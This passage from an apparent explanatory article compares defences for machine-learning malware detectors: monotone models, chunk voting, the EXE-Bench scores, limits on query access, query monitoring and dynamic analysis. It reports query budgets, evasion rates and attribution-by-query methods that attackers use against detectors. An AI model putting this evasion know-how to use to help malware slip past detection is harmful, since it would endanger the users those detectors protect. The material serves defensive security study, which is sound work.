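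Some of the loss is unavoidable. If a benign app contains every feature of a malicious one, a monotone detector must give the benign app at least as high a score. When detectors used a fixed list of 10,000 features, 32% of the malware had such a benign counterpart, but only 3% did when MalSets used every string. For Windows programs, a monotone detector couldn't treat certificates as evidence that a file is benign, so some legitimate developers would probably face more false alarms.

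### Accuracy, robustness and speed together

Separate studies of these defences use different files and attacks. EXE-Bench, the July 2026 ranking of 30 detectors by Ponte and colleagues, avoids this problem. It includes versions with chunk voting and randomised smoothing but no monotone models. Each detector gets four scores between 0 and 1, and the overall score is their average:

- Accuracy is the F1 score on files from the same period as the training data.
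- Ageing is the average F1 score on files dated 2019 to 2022, after training on files from 2017 or earlier.
- Robustness is the average detection rate for altered malware as the size of the changes grows.
- Speed is e^(−t), where t is the average time per file in seconds.

The table shows six of the detectors. BBDnn is the deeper network from the audit comparison above.

| Detector | Overall | Accuracy | Ageing | Robustness | Speed |
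|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trees on EMBER features | 0.86 | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| BBDnn | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.98 |
| BBDnn with chunk voting | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| MalConv | 0.67 | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.18 | 0.98 |
| MalConv with chunk voting | 0.62 | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.11 | 0.99 |
| MalConv with random deletion | 0.46 | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.14 | 0.19 |

MalConv matched the trees on accuracy but was far less robust, so a developer who tested only accuracy would have had no reason to prefer the trees. Chunk voting made both networks in the table less robust, although it helped two weaker ones. Ponte and colleagues suggest that robustness fell because injected pieces of legitimate programs added votes for "benign".

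This contradicts the results of Gibert and colleagues, but the tests were different. EXE-Bench gives 32,768 bytes as an example of its fixed chunk size, which is 64 times the size in the earlier study. At that size, a 100 KB file would have four votes instead of 200. The robustness score also covers additions of several megabytes, often larger than the original file, and no chunk-voting guarantee applies to those. Chunk voting therefore still seems useful against changes that are small relative to the file. EXE-Bench gives little reason to rely on it against large additions, especially since its tests of the defended models used only files altered to fool other detectors.

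BBDnn may have been robust because it reads only the first 100 KB of a file, which could exclude much of the added content. The trees' score of 0.80 also depends on the test's limit of 500 queries per attack. Sun and colleagues used an average of 6,210 queries against an older model of the same type and had a success rate of up to 52%.

The overall ranking depends on weighting the four scores equally. If the speed score were left out, BBDnn with random deletion would rise from 22nd place to 4th. A mail server that can hold a message for a few seconds could reasonably use a different detector from a laptop that checks every program before it starts.

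### Limits on access

A service can also make attribution harder by returning labels without scores. This raises the number of queries needed but does not prevent attribution. In the earlier calculation, a weight of 0.05 equalled two standard errors after 256 queries with scores and, in the worst case, after 1,600 with labels alone. At 0.35 seconds per query, that is about one and a half minutes with scores and nine minutes with labels.

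Hiding scores also hurts a service's honest users. Analysts can't sort suspicious files by score, and a developer whose program triggers a false alarm can't tell whether a revision has helped. An outside auditor looking for shortcuts needs the same extra queries as an attacker.

Results from Herzog and colleagues suggest the benefit would be small. With up to 100 additions per app, attackers who saw only labels evaded the non-monotone detectors 62% of the time on average, or 83% if they also knew which features the detectors used. Two methods that used queries to guide their choices reached 61% and 90%.

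A service can monitor queries for patterns that suggest an attack. *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* (2022) describes a scheme in which the service stores a user's last k queries and measures how much a new one differs from them on average. If the difference is below a threshold, the service treats the new query as part of an attack. Attribution queries fit this pattern because they are so similar to one another. With 50 equal regions, any two copies of a file from an occlusion test are at least 96% identical.

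*MalProtect* (2023), the first such defence for malware detectors, combines several warning signs. A single similarity threshold could easily flag a software company that submits successive builds of the same program, or an analyst trying to explain a verdict. Monitoring seems most useful for choosing which accounts to slow down or review, since blocking them outright would harm these users. A limit on near-identical files would inconvenience ordinary customers less than a limit on all files, because most submit each file only once. Neither limit works if the service can't link queries to one user, or if the detector runs on the attacker's own computer.

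A product that shows attributions next to its verdicts spares an attacker the queries needed to estimate them. If the detector returns scores, though, about 1,000 queries are enough to estimate the weights of 50 regions with a standard error near 0.013, which takes about six minutes at roughly three queries per second. Withholding attributions would then delay an attacker by only a few minutes, and analysts would lose a useful aid for every file they examine. A service could instead show attributions to verified analysts and only labels to everyone else.

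### Adding analysis of the running program

Changes that fool a static detector are useful to a malware author only if the program still does the same harm. A detector that observes the running program can therefore catch what the static one missed. In *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection*, Chistyakov, Lobacheva and colleagues (2018) apply the monotone approach to logs of a program's actions. A new line in the log can never lower the estimated probability that the program is malicious, so harmless activity can't offset an earlier suspicious action. The detector can also raise an alarm partway through a run, because later activity can't reverse the verdict.

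*Analysis of Machine Learning Approaches to Packing Detection* (2021) notes that running every file is impractical for most detection engines, so analysts run files mainly to create signatures and study new samples. In 2026, Ponte and colleagues still described the computing and deployment costs as huge.

A defender could run fewer files by selecting only those with the least secure static verdicts. With chunk voting, these are the files with narrow margins, such as 51 malicious votes to 49 benign. For other detectors, a few deletion tests could identify verdicts that depend on one small region. Honest users would then wait longer only for borderline files. This selection would still miss malware that has added enough benign content to win the static vote easily, so it makes sense to also run a random sample of files with confident benign verdicts. Even then, malware that stays inactive while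 under observation would escape, because its log would contain nothing to raise the score.
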